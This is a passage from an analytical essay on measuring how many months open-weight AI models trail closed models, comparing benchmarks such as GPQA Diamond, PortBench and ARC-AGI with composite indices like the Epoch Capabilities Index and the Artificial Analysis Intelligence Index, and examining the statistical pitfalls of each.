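OpenAI has sold "Pro" versions of several models, which use more computation for each answer. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 on the ECI and GPT-5.4 Pro, released the same day in March 2026, scores 157.7. Suppose an open-weight model scores 157. If Pro versions are eligible, its lag is measured from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Excluding them moves the starting point to the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April and shortens the lag by 49 days.

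A rule that selects models by name no longer works well, because OpenAI has replaced a separate model with a setting. It now advises users of GPT-5 Pro to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol in its "pro" mode. The highest setting doesn't always score best, either. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0 with medium effort and 148.5 with high effort. By May 2026, it gave all effort settings of a model the same score, so readers no longer have to choose a setting but also can't see how the settings differ.

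Any limit on effort should be the same for closed and open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has "high" and "max" settings too, and comparing its "high" setting with a closed model's maximum would make the lag look longer than it is. An estimator who cares about both effort and price can limit the cost of each task instead.

**Systems with fallbacks.** According to Mozilla, the Intelligence Index scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol include their fallbacks. People who download weights get a single model unless they add a fallback themselves. In a comparison of the models themselves, fallbacks to a weaker model can make the estimated lag too short, because an open-weight model may outscore the closed system while the underlying closed model is still ahead. This could easily happen when scores are close, and Mozilla put an open-weight model only two points behind Fable 5.

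**Manual exclusions.** *How far behind is open-source AI?* leaves out Solar Mini, which would otherwise count as an open-weight record in early 2024. The current version of the index uses tests so hard that all models from that time score close to the bottom. Their order is therefore unreliable, and Solar Mini ranked above models that were clearly stronger. Leaving it out is reasonable, but anyone estimating the lag should name such exclusions, as the chart does, so that readers can reverse them.

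**Restrictive licences.** Epoch AI sorts open-weight models by licence into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial, and counts all three as open. The date when an open model matches a closed one can depend on which licences are included. Llama 3.1-405B, which has a restricted licence, reached 129 points on the ECI in July 2024. Qwen2.5-72B was the first model with an unrestricted licence to reach that score, 58 days later. A company that wants to build a product may need the later date. The earlier date is better for questions about misuse, because a licence does little to stop someone willing to break it.

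Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Max are closed, so they belong on the closed side of the comparison even though they are Chinese. Including them doesn't change the ECI frontier, because American closed models were well ahead when the Qwen models came out.

Closed Chinese models matter to anyone who treats the lag between open and closed models as a lag between China and the United States. The two lags have been similar because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American. But Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, released on 31 March 2026, scored 149.1 on the ECI, ahead of the open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 148.2, so the best Chinese model was a closed one until Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed it a week later.

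Reports often switch between comparing open models with closed ones and comparing China with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented Mozilla's figure for the lag between open and closed models as a lag between China and the United States. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* was more careful, estimating before Moonshot had released K3's weights that one gap or the other had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, only the gap between China and the United States would have shrunk.

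**National subsets of open-weight models.** A government that doesn't want its agencies to use Chinese models needs to know the lag of the best American open-weight model, which can be much longer than that of the best Chinese one. In summer 2025, the best Chinese open-weight model on the ECI was the updated Qwen3, which lagged o3 by 100 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released eleven days later, lagged o1 by 231 days. In December 2026, Raschka still found the American leader, Amazon Ergo, about three months further behind than the Chinese leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

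## Measuring the lag on a single benchmark

A single benchmark is the simplest source of scores for the formula, because nobody has to decide how to weight mathematics against coding. The result is also easy to interpret. A company that wants to rewrite old software in a newer programming language can learn more from a test of that task than from an index of general ability.

The trouble is that two respectable benchmarks can disagree about the same models. In summer 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with four others. Here are two sets of scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each with its standard error (roughly how far chance tends to move a score):

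| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GPQA Diamond is a public set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests how well models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 19 days earlier. On PortBench, it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. CAISI also found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag on PortBench was at least four months.

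### Ceilings and guessing floors

Saturation explains part of the disagreement. All five models scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, and most of the differences are no larger than the errors. The closed models may well be better at science than GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 misses so few questions that the benchmark can't show a large gap. When Epoch AI compared models on this benchmark in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 was 20 points ahead of Phi-4, the best open-weight model at the time of o1's release. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was four points ahead of GLM-5.2. Open-weight models may have caught up somewhat, but the ceiling on scores would have narrowed the gap even if they had not.

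Saturation tends to make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, because their scores can keep rising after the closed models' scores have neared the maximum. It doesn't distort lags measured at lower scores, which date from when the benchmark still separated the models. GPQA Diamond is therefore still useful for measuring how far R1 lagged behind o1-preview, but not for measuring GLM-5.2's lag.

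Models can reach the top score on even hard tests within months. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the best score in CAISI's July report was Mythos Preview's 57%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by early October a new closed model had scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a score of 100% clearly leaves no room to measure further improvement.

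At the low end of the scale, guessing can hide real differences between models. A model that knows nothing would still score about 25% on questions with four options. In Epoch AI's early results on GPQA Diamond, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from April 2024, both scored 33%. This suggests that open developers matched that version of GPT-4 in ten months. But on the ECI, DeepSeek-V2, released three weeks after Mixtral 8x22B, was still slightly below GPT-4.

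A simple correction shows how little those scores of 33% mean. If s is the score and g is the share that pure guessing would earn, then

corrected score = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With a score of s = 0.33 and a guessing rate of g = 0.25, the corrected score is 0.11. This means GPT-4 and Mixtral each answered roughly one question in nine without guessing, and the standard error of each score was more than three points. The correction never changes which model is ahead, but it shows that these scores are too close to chance to use for estimating the lag.

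Even a test that models can't pass by guessing can have a floor, at zero. Epoch AI's SpireClimb measures how well models play the video game Slay the Spire. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models win more than 90% of games at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% and the other models win almost none. If an open-weight model wins no games at that level, its score can't be used to tell whether it is two months behind or twelve.

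### Noise and missing models

Between the floor and the ceiling, the main problem is noise. For a test of n independent questions and a score of p, the standard error is about

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. At a score of 91.4%, the formula gives an error of 2.0 points, the same as CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2. Halving the error would take four times as many questions.

A few points of noise in a benchmark score can change the estimated lag by weeks. Suppose we use only CAISI's scores to estimate when open-weight models first reached 40% on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scored 43.8%, so we would use its release date. But that score has a standard error of 5.4 points, so V4 Pro could easily have scored 39%. The estimated lag would then have been 53 days longer, ending with GLM-5.2's release on 16 June.

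Models that were never tested on a benchmark distort the lag in the same way as models that an estimator excludes. An untested closed model can make the estimated lag too short, and an untested open-weight model can make it too long. Private benchmarks are especially prone to this because only the people who hold the questions can add a model. One reader of *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. ARC Prize's newest open-weight result on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, was for Kimi K2.5 from January 2026.

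CAISI's own run of ARC-AGI-2 gave V4 Pro 46%, but the analysts did not use that score to fill the gap because the test conditions differed. CAISI's scores for closed models were about six points lower than ARC Prize's: 63% against 69% for Opus 4.6, and 79% against 85% for GPT-5.5. Comparing CAISI's score for V4 Pro with ARC Prize's scores for closed models would probably have made the open-weight model look weaker than it was.

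### Seventeen benchmarks, timed separately

Their own solution was to measure the lag on many benchmarks separately and pool the results. They took almost all of their scores from Epoch AI's public Benchmarking Hub. For most benchmarks, they set a threshold at every five percentage points, starting from 5%, and measured the lag at each one. The 17 benchmarks yielded about 110 usable data points.

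Some benchmarks needed different thresholds. METR scores a model by the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, so those thresholds are in minutes. On ARC-AGI-2, where several scores were close together, the analysts spaced the thresholds more closely. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark. Otherwise, if a closed model jumped from 20% to 50% and an open-weight model later did the same, a single lag would have counted as six data points.

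They then checked whether the models on record were plausibly the first to reach each threshold. They rejected a threshold if a major model was missing and would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to accept a threshold that they thought Opus 4.7 had been too cautious about. These judgements are a weak point, because nobody knows how an untested model would have scored and every correction added a threshold. But the analysts published the data, the code and their reasons, so a critic can remove the disputed points and see what changes.

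The measured lag was 4–6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the eight private ones. Both sets show the lag growing since R1. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the analysts see this agreement as evidence, though not proof, that the trend is real. They also repeated the analysis with only Chinese models on the open-weight side. The results hardly changed for the period after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the lag before then was notably longer.

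These averages aren't quite the same as the lag at a model's own score. One data point puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, and the same reader wondered how that could be, since Grok 4 had outscored K2.5 and was only about six months older. K2.5 also closed an older gap at a lower score, which closed models had reached about ten months before any open-weight model on record. The analysts assign every such gap to the release date of the open-weight model that closes it. If ARC Prize gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an official score of 40% or 52%, it would be about five months behind at the higher thresholds and eight or nine months behind at the lower ones.

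A benchmark with few open-weight models will tend to show a longer lag, because the next one tested will pass several old thresholds at once, and each can add a long gap to the average. The rejection rule should remove the worst cases, but the gaps in METR's and ARC Prize's coverage suggest that some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may come from late testing rather than weak models. One of the analysts said that scores like these for V4 Pro could affect the results.

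### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

The analysts' main explanation is that open developers train towards public tests more than closed developers do. They may fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, or keep adjusting a model until its test score rises. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare the practice to teaching a student to the SAT. It shortens the lag only if open developers do it more, because if both groups did it equally, both would reach each threshold early and the lag would stay about the same.

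CAISI's results fit this explanation. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on the private PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Closed models can have this problem too. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included old software flaws, so it built a second version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months.

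The public and private sets also differ in what they test. When the analysts sorted the benchmarks by type, reasoning benchmarks had the longest lag, but all three are private. The analysts suspect that privacy affects the lag more than subject does, but they can't determine this from the data because the set has no public reasoning benchmark.

The quality of the scores differs as well. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 check where each benchmark's scores came from:

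| Origin of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, same set-up for every model | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly so, but with a real reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely from developers or outside submissions, or not comparable | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

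Developers usually report scores under settings that suit their own models. If developers of both closed and open-weight models do this, the estimated lag could be too long or too short. On Humanity's Last Exam, self-reporting probably makes it too short. Epoch AI's data had almost no Chinese open-weight models for this test, so the analysts added five by hand from public and self-reported sources. The first open-weight model to reach each score threshold is always one of those five, whereas most of the closed models' scores come from the official leaderboard.

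Two of the private tests may instead favor closed models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its models' scores. The ARC-AGI puzzles are only "semi-private". Nobody can download them, but ARC Prize has to send them to a closed developer's API to test its model, whereas it can test open-weight models through a separate hosting company. If either arrangement helped closed models reach the thresholds sooner, the measured lag is too long.

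Hosting companies can also distort the measured lag. Testers with private questions often choose a host that promises not to store any data. The analysts do this for WeirdML, which they run themselves, and they know that METR and Epoch AI do the same. Some hosts run open-weight models slightly badly because of bugs or faulty settings, which makes the models look weaker and the lag longer, mostly on private benchmarks. Testers can compare several hosts, but a small loss of quality is hard to detect.

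The group with more entries also benefits more from luck. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose the threshold is 50% and every model in a group has a true level of 48%, with a standard error of three points. Each model has about a 25% chance of reaching 50% by luck. The chance that at least one does is 58% with three models and about 95% with ten. Benchmarks typically cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models tend to cross too early, which makes the estimated lag too long on both public and private tests.

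Most of the known errors in the private-test result therefore overstate the lag, while training towards public tests makes the public-test result understate it. For the skills in these benchmarks, the best guess is probably between the two results, and neither 4 months nor 10 is a safe figure to quote alone.

The analysts, however, speculate that the lag is even longer on everyday work than on private benchmarks, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial that gives this some support. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the leading closed models did best. But the trial didn't measure a lag, and a shortfall on 11 tasks could correspond to almost any number of months.

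### How the type of task changes the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on two kinds of task, which makes its results easier to compare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places GLM-5.2 about four months behind the closed frontier on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, where it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On long simulated attacks, which require planning and carrying out many steps autonomously, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

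DeepSeek V4 Pro also lagged further behind on long tasks than on short ones. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On the long tasks it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so the lag was more than seven months.

The four-month result is firmer. It held at all four levels of difficulty, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models when AISI used a larger set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as much computation per task. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls halfway through a long task, the scores can't show whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of the plan.

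AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its tests slightly underestimate them. That would make both lags a little too long but wouldn't obviously explain the difference between them. AISI also measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its cybersecurity results therefore suggest that the lag was shrinking, while the pooled benchmarks suggest that it had been growing since R1.

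A test of visual reasoning gives another long lag. Epoch AI photographed three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the task as spotting assembly mistakes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its general index. A longer lag is plausible for a visual task, but the two figures also come from different months and methods.

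The furniture test has only 60 photos, so scores between 50% and 80% have a calculated standard error of five to six and a half points. The closed frontier was rising by about five points a month, so an error of that size in one model's score shifts the estimated lag by about a month. Noise matters less here than on GPQA Diamond, even though the test is smaller, because closed models were improving so fast. The true error is probably larger than calculated because the photos come from just three builds, and a model that misunderstands one design may get many of its photos wrong.

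### Choosing a benchmark

Before measuring the lag, an estimator should check that the closed and open-weight models were tested under the same conditions. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. With thresholds five points apart, that difference is enough to move a model across one or two of them. Reasoning effort can matter even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scores 44 at maximum effort and 30 at low effort.

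Testing models under the same conditions should include hosting them equally well. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that its setup wasn't lowering the model's performance. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat this check, and self-hosting also keeps private questions away from other companies.

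The test also needs headroom. Both models should score at least two standard errors below the ceiling and above the guessing level, and the best closed models' scores should still be rising. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends looking beyond short, text-only questions that are easy to mark, since visual tasks and longer ones are further from saturation. A new test can still be a bad one. Epoch AI has begun reviewing the quality of published benchmarks. Of the eight in its October 2026 batch, it rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge the other four.

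Private questions are better than public ones, and recent questions are better still, because a model can't have trained on material that didn't exist when it was trained. When neither is available, a game's sequel can help check whether models are relying on prior knowledge of the original. Epoch AI also had models play Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026 and was less familiar to them than the first game. The top models did reasonably well, so their scores on the first game probably didn't come only from prior knowledge.

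Finally, the testers should have run every serious contender from both groups. An estimator can check this by listing the main releases around each crossing and looking for any without a score. If one of those could have crossed first, the lag is only a rough bound. Very few benchmarks pass all these checks over a long period, and the analysts who timed the 17 benchmarks said this shortage was their main difficulty.

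## Measuring the lag on a composite index

A composite index addresses the shortage of long-lived benchmarks by linking short-lived ones. A test that saturated in 2024 still distinguishes between models from 2023, and a harder test can distinguish between later ones. If enough models took both tests, their results can be combined into one score per model, and the usual formula for the lag, D − T, applies.

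The method used to combine benchmarks into a composite index can change the estimated lag as much as the choice of a single benchmark can. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was 3.5 months behind closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and 9.8 months behind on one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, a short guide to the index. Hardly any model has been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI relies on overlaps in which benchmarks models were tested on. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark A and a new model only on benchmark B. If other models were tested on both, their results show how much harder B is than A, which lets Epoch AI place the old and new models on one scale.

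*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Google DeepMind funded the work and some of its researchers took part, and Google's models are among those the index ranks. Epoch AI runs the index independently and has published the code.

The current version rests on one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives in this form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, controls how fast the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

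| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Turning the equation round gives the capability that a single score p implies:

C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

A score of 60% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of 147.3 on the ECI scale, while 60% on WeirdML implies 150.5. If a model scored 60% on both, the fitted estimate would fall between the two. If the tests were equally noisy, it would be closer to 147.3, because ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark and so measures capability more precisely at this level. Around 60%, an error of five percentage points moves the ARC-AGI estimate by 1.0 ECI point and the WeirdML estimate by 2.6. When the frontier rises by 14 points a year, those shifts correspond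 to 26 and 68 days of lag.

The logistic curve also accounts for benchmark ceilings. Going from 50% to 52% on ARC-AGI implies a gain of 0.4 ECI points, while going from 95% to 97% implies a gain of 2.5. But scores near the ceiling are a poor guide to capability, since mistakes on a couple of questions could produce the same difference. They also have less influence on the fit. Other things being equal, a score of 95% has about a fifth as much as a score of 50%.

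Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume which models are ahead. Each model's capability estimate is an average over the plausible values, with a 90% interval.

Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If their raw capabilities were 1 and 3, for example, a model with a raw capability of 2.5 would score 145. These two scores are fixed, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two models.

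A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. This rule excludes models that the available tests can't place on the scale, but it can also delay the entry of a record-setting open-weight model. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI a month after its release.

### What refitting does to old scores

Every new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of models released years ago. Here are some of the scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, next to those that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

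| Model | October 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130.0 | 130.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 132.3 | 133.1 | +0.8 |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 134.8 | 140.6 | +5.8 |
| R1, May 2025 update (open-weight) | 139.6 | 142.2 | +2.6 |
| o1 | 140.6 | 142.8 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 144.2 | 147.3 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 146.1 | 146.7 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |

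None of these models had changed, but Epoch AI had added benchmark results and changed its scoring procedure. In October it scored each reasoning effort separately. In March 2026, according to Aigazine, an AI news site, it began using each model's strongest result across all settings. This may have raised some models' scores more than others', because some have many more settings.

T stays the same as long as the order of the models does, because the formula uses scores only to determine whether a closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight one. Adding three points to every score or doubling every score therefore doesn't change the lag, although doubling would double the score gap.

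o1 and the updated R1 come close to this case. Both rose by about two and a half points, and o1 stayed just ahead. R1's update is therefore 162 days behind on either table.

Kimi K2's score rose much more than those of the closed models near it. In October it scored below o1-mini, released in September 2024, which gives a lag of 303 days. By May it scored above o1-mini, so the first closed model to match it was o1, released in December 2024, and the lag was 207 days. The refit alone cut Kimi K2's lag by more than three months.

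Mixing scores from the two tables is worse than using either table alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, after the October table, and scored 146.5 in the second table. In that second table, o3 also reaches 146.5, and it came out in April, which gives a lag of 229 days. In the October table, o3 scores below 146.5 and GPT-5 is the first closed model to reach it, so taking the closed models' scores from there gives a lag of only 116 days. Anyone estimating the lag should take all the scores from the same fit, preferably the latest, and report the date of that fit.

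### The Intelligence Index and its versions

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is much simpler, because it is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard settings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, the current one:

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
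| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2, hard subset (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, calculated category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0.

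The AA-Briefcase component starts out as an Elo rating rather than a percentage. It tests models on business projects that would last several weeks, with thousands of files, and AI judges compare pairs of submissions to produce the ratings. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,300 becomes 0.4, which adds 6 points to the total. Artificial Analysis freezes that contribution when it adds a model, so the ratings of an old closed model and a new open-weight one may come from different rounds of comparisons.

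Because the index uses fixed weights and does not estimate how difficult each test is, a harder test lowers every model's total. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score had dropped from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the best models had clearly improved. Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026, four of which began in September. Every evaluation in June's version 4.1 had been changed or removed by version 5.0 in October.

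Comparing scores from different versions can therefore reverse the order of models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported 54 points for Kimi K2.6 and 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro under version 4.0. GLM-5.2 got 51 points in June under version 4.1. It was the best open-weight model on that version, but comparing the scores directly would rank it below the other two.

An estimator can't always use the latest version of the index, because Artificial Analysis often doesn't have results for old models on new tests. Of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery on 2 November 2026, 87 had a page at Artificial Analysis but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. Globaia, a website that charts the progress of AI, switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI that month for this reason. Measuring the lag requires old scores more than most comparisons do, since T may lie a year in the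 past.

Artificial Analysis has a separate scale, the Progress Index, which it describes as a single, consistent scale for comparing models released years apart. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory, which attributes a drop in scores on a hard new test to the test's difficulty. Each model appears at its highest-scoring effort setting. Artificial Analysis now uses this index for its chart of open-weight and closed models.

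datamager built a similar scale from Artificial Analysis's published results, but froze every model's score once it had been calculated. New benchmarks then can't change an old lag. The drawback is that early mistakes stay too. If Epoch AI had frozen its October scores, Kimi K2 would still be almost six points lower than the later evidence suggests.

### The lag on version 4.1 and on the ECI

The chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses version 4.1 of the index for every model, which avoids mixing versions. Of the 324 open-weight models in its data from 17 June 2026, 23 set a record when they came out. The chart shows a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2, which suggests that the lag of open-weight models fell from almost ten months to two or three in a year and a half.

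The ECI shows no such fall:

| Open-weight record | Intelligence Index v4.1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3: 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus | DeepSeek-V3: 3.5 months behind o1-preview and o1-mini |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2.2 months behind Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6: 5.0 months behind Gemini 3 Pro |

The upper row is probably a floor effect, like the one that kept Solar Mini off the chart. Older models score so poorly on version 4.1 that a small difference can decide which closed model counts as the match, and this may well also affect models from late 2024. On the ECI, which also includes easier tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored more than five points above Claude 3 Opus in October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own set of older tests, found DeepSeek-V3 level with GPT-4o, which gives a lag of about 7.5 months. No other source's figures support a match with Claude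 3 Opus, so 9.8 months is probably too long.

The result in the lower row has a different cause. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 all came out before Sonnet 4.6 and score higher than it on the ECI. If any of them had reached V4 Pro's level on version 4.1, the chart would have matched V4 Pro to that model instead of Sonnet 4.6, so all three must have scored below V4 Pro unless they were missing from the data. Version 4.1 gave 34% of the weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with tools, and this may have favoured the newest closed and open-weight models.

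The index version also affects which models appear in the chart. V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scored two points below it on version 4.0, so it would not have counted as a record. It qualified only because it scored higher than Kimi K2.6 on version 4.1. The smallest lag on the chart therefore depends on an update Artificial Analysis made about six weeks after V4 Pro's release.

### A forecast of zero lag

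*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fits a line to the falling lag on the Intelligence Index and extends it to zero on 3 December. The title is partly a joke, and the rest of the article argues against the forecast. It does so even though Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, which sells inference (running AI models for customers) and stands to gain if buyers believe that open-weight models are catching up.

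Artificial Analysis publishes results for 18 measures, and Dborin repeated the calculation for each one, month by month. The average of the 18 lags stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures grew somewhat.

Raschka's calculation on the Progress Index puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December itself. This tests the forecast only approximately, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the version of the Intelligence Index that Dborin used. Still, the lag wasn't zero, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 31 points below the best closed model. The flat average of just under five months was too long, but it was closer than zero.

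The forecast was always sensitive to the choice of data points. A line from DeepSeek-V3's lag of 9.8 months to V4 Pro's 2.2 months reaches zero in September 2026. Ending the line instead at GLM-5.2, which came less than two months later and had a lag of 3.4 months, moves the date to March 2027. Dborin's line used more points and so would have moved less, but its slope still depended on the long lags of 2024. If a floor effect inflated those lags, as it probably did for DeepSeek-V3, much of the downward trend disappears.

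### Why a composite disagrees with its parts

Dborin's two results look contradictory, since the composite consists of tests like those in the average. Some algebra shows how both can be right. Suppose the closed frontier on benchmark i rises steadily by r_i points a month, and the best open-weight model is g_i points below it. The lag on that benchmark is

lag_i = g_i ÷ r_i

If the composite gives benchmark i a weight of w_i, and the same models lead on every benchmark, its lag is

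composite lag = Σ w_i g_i ÷ Σ w_i r_i = Σ (w_i r_i × lag_i) ÷ Σ (w_i r_i)

The composite lag is therefore also an average of the separate lags, but each lag counts in proportion to its benchmark's weight in the index multiplied by the speed of progress on that benchmark. With equal index weights, a benchmark on which scores are rising quickly affects the result much more than one on which they barely move, whereas a plain average of lags counts both equally.

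If scores on a coding test rise by 3 points a month and the lag is 1.5 months, the score gap is 4.5 points. If scores on a science test rise by 1 point a month and the lag is 6 months, the gap is 6 points. An equally weighted composite of the two has a gap of 5.25 points and rises by 2 points a month, so its lag is about 2.6 months, compared with 3.75 months for the plain average of the two lags.

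The plain average has the opposite bias, because it can hide a large change in one area. If 18 lags average 5 months and the coding lag is 15, the other 17 must average 4.4. If the coding lag then falls to 1.5 months, the overall average stays at 5 if the average of the others rises to just 5.2. Dborin found roughly this pattern, with a large fall in coding and modest increases in most other areas.

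Specialised models can push the composite lag outside the range of the separate lags altogether, as in this invented example:

| Model | Released in month | Coding | Science | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model X | 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Closed model Y | 0 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Closed model Z | 8 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Open-weight model | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The open-weight model is 10 months behind X in coding and 10 months behind Y in science. But no closed model reached its composite score until Z did, so its composite lag is only 2 months. Specialised open-weight models have the reverse effect. If one leads in coding and another in science, the separate lags can be short even though no single open-weight model has a high composite score.

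The composite lag is useful to a company that wants one model for everything. A company that can use different models for programming and research questions will learn more from the separate lags for each area. The composite still needs a breakdown beside it, because a fall from ten months to three could reflect progress in every area or a large gain in coding alone.

### CAISI's aggregate estimate

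CAISI (2026) also derived a lag from an aggregate score. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier, a much longer lag than the Intelligence Index gives.

The method is a close relative of the ECI, with two main differences. CAISI fits a difficulty for each individual task instead of each benchmark, and gives all tasks the same slope:

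probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

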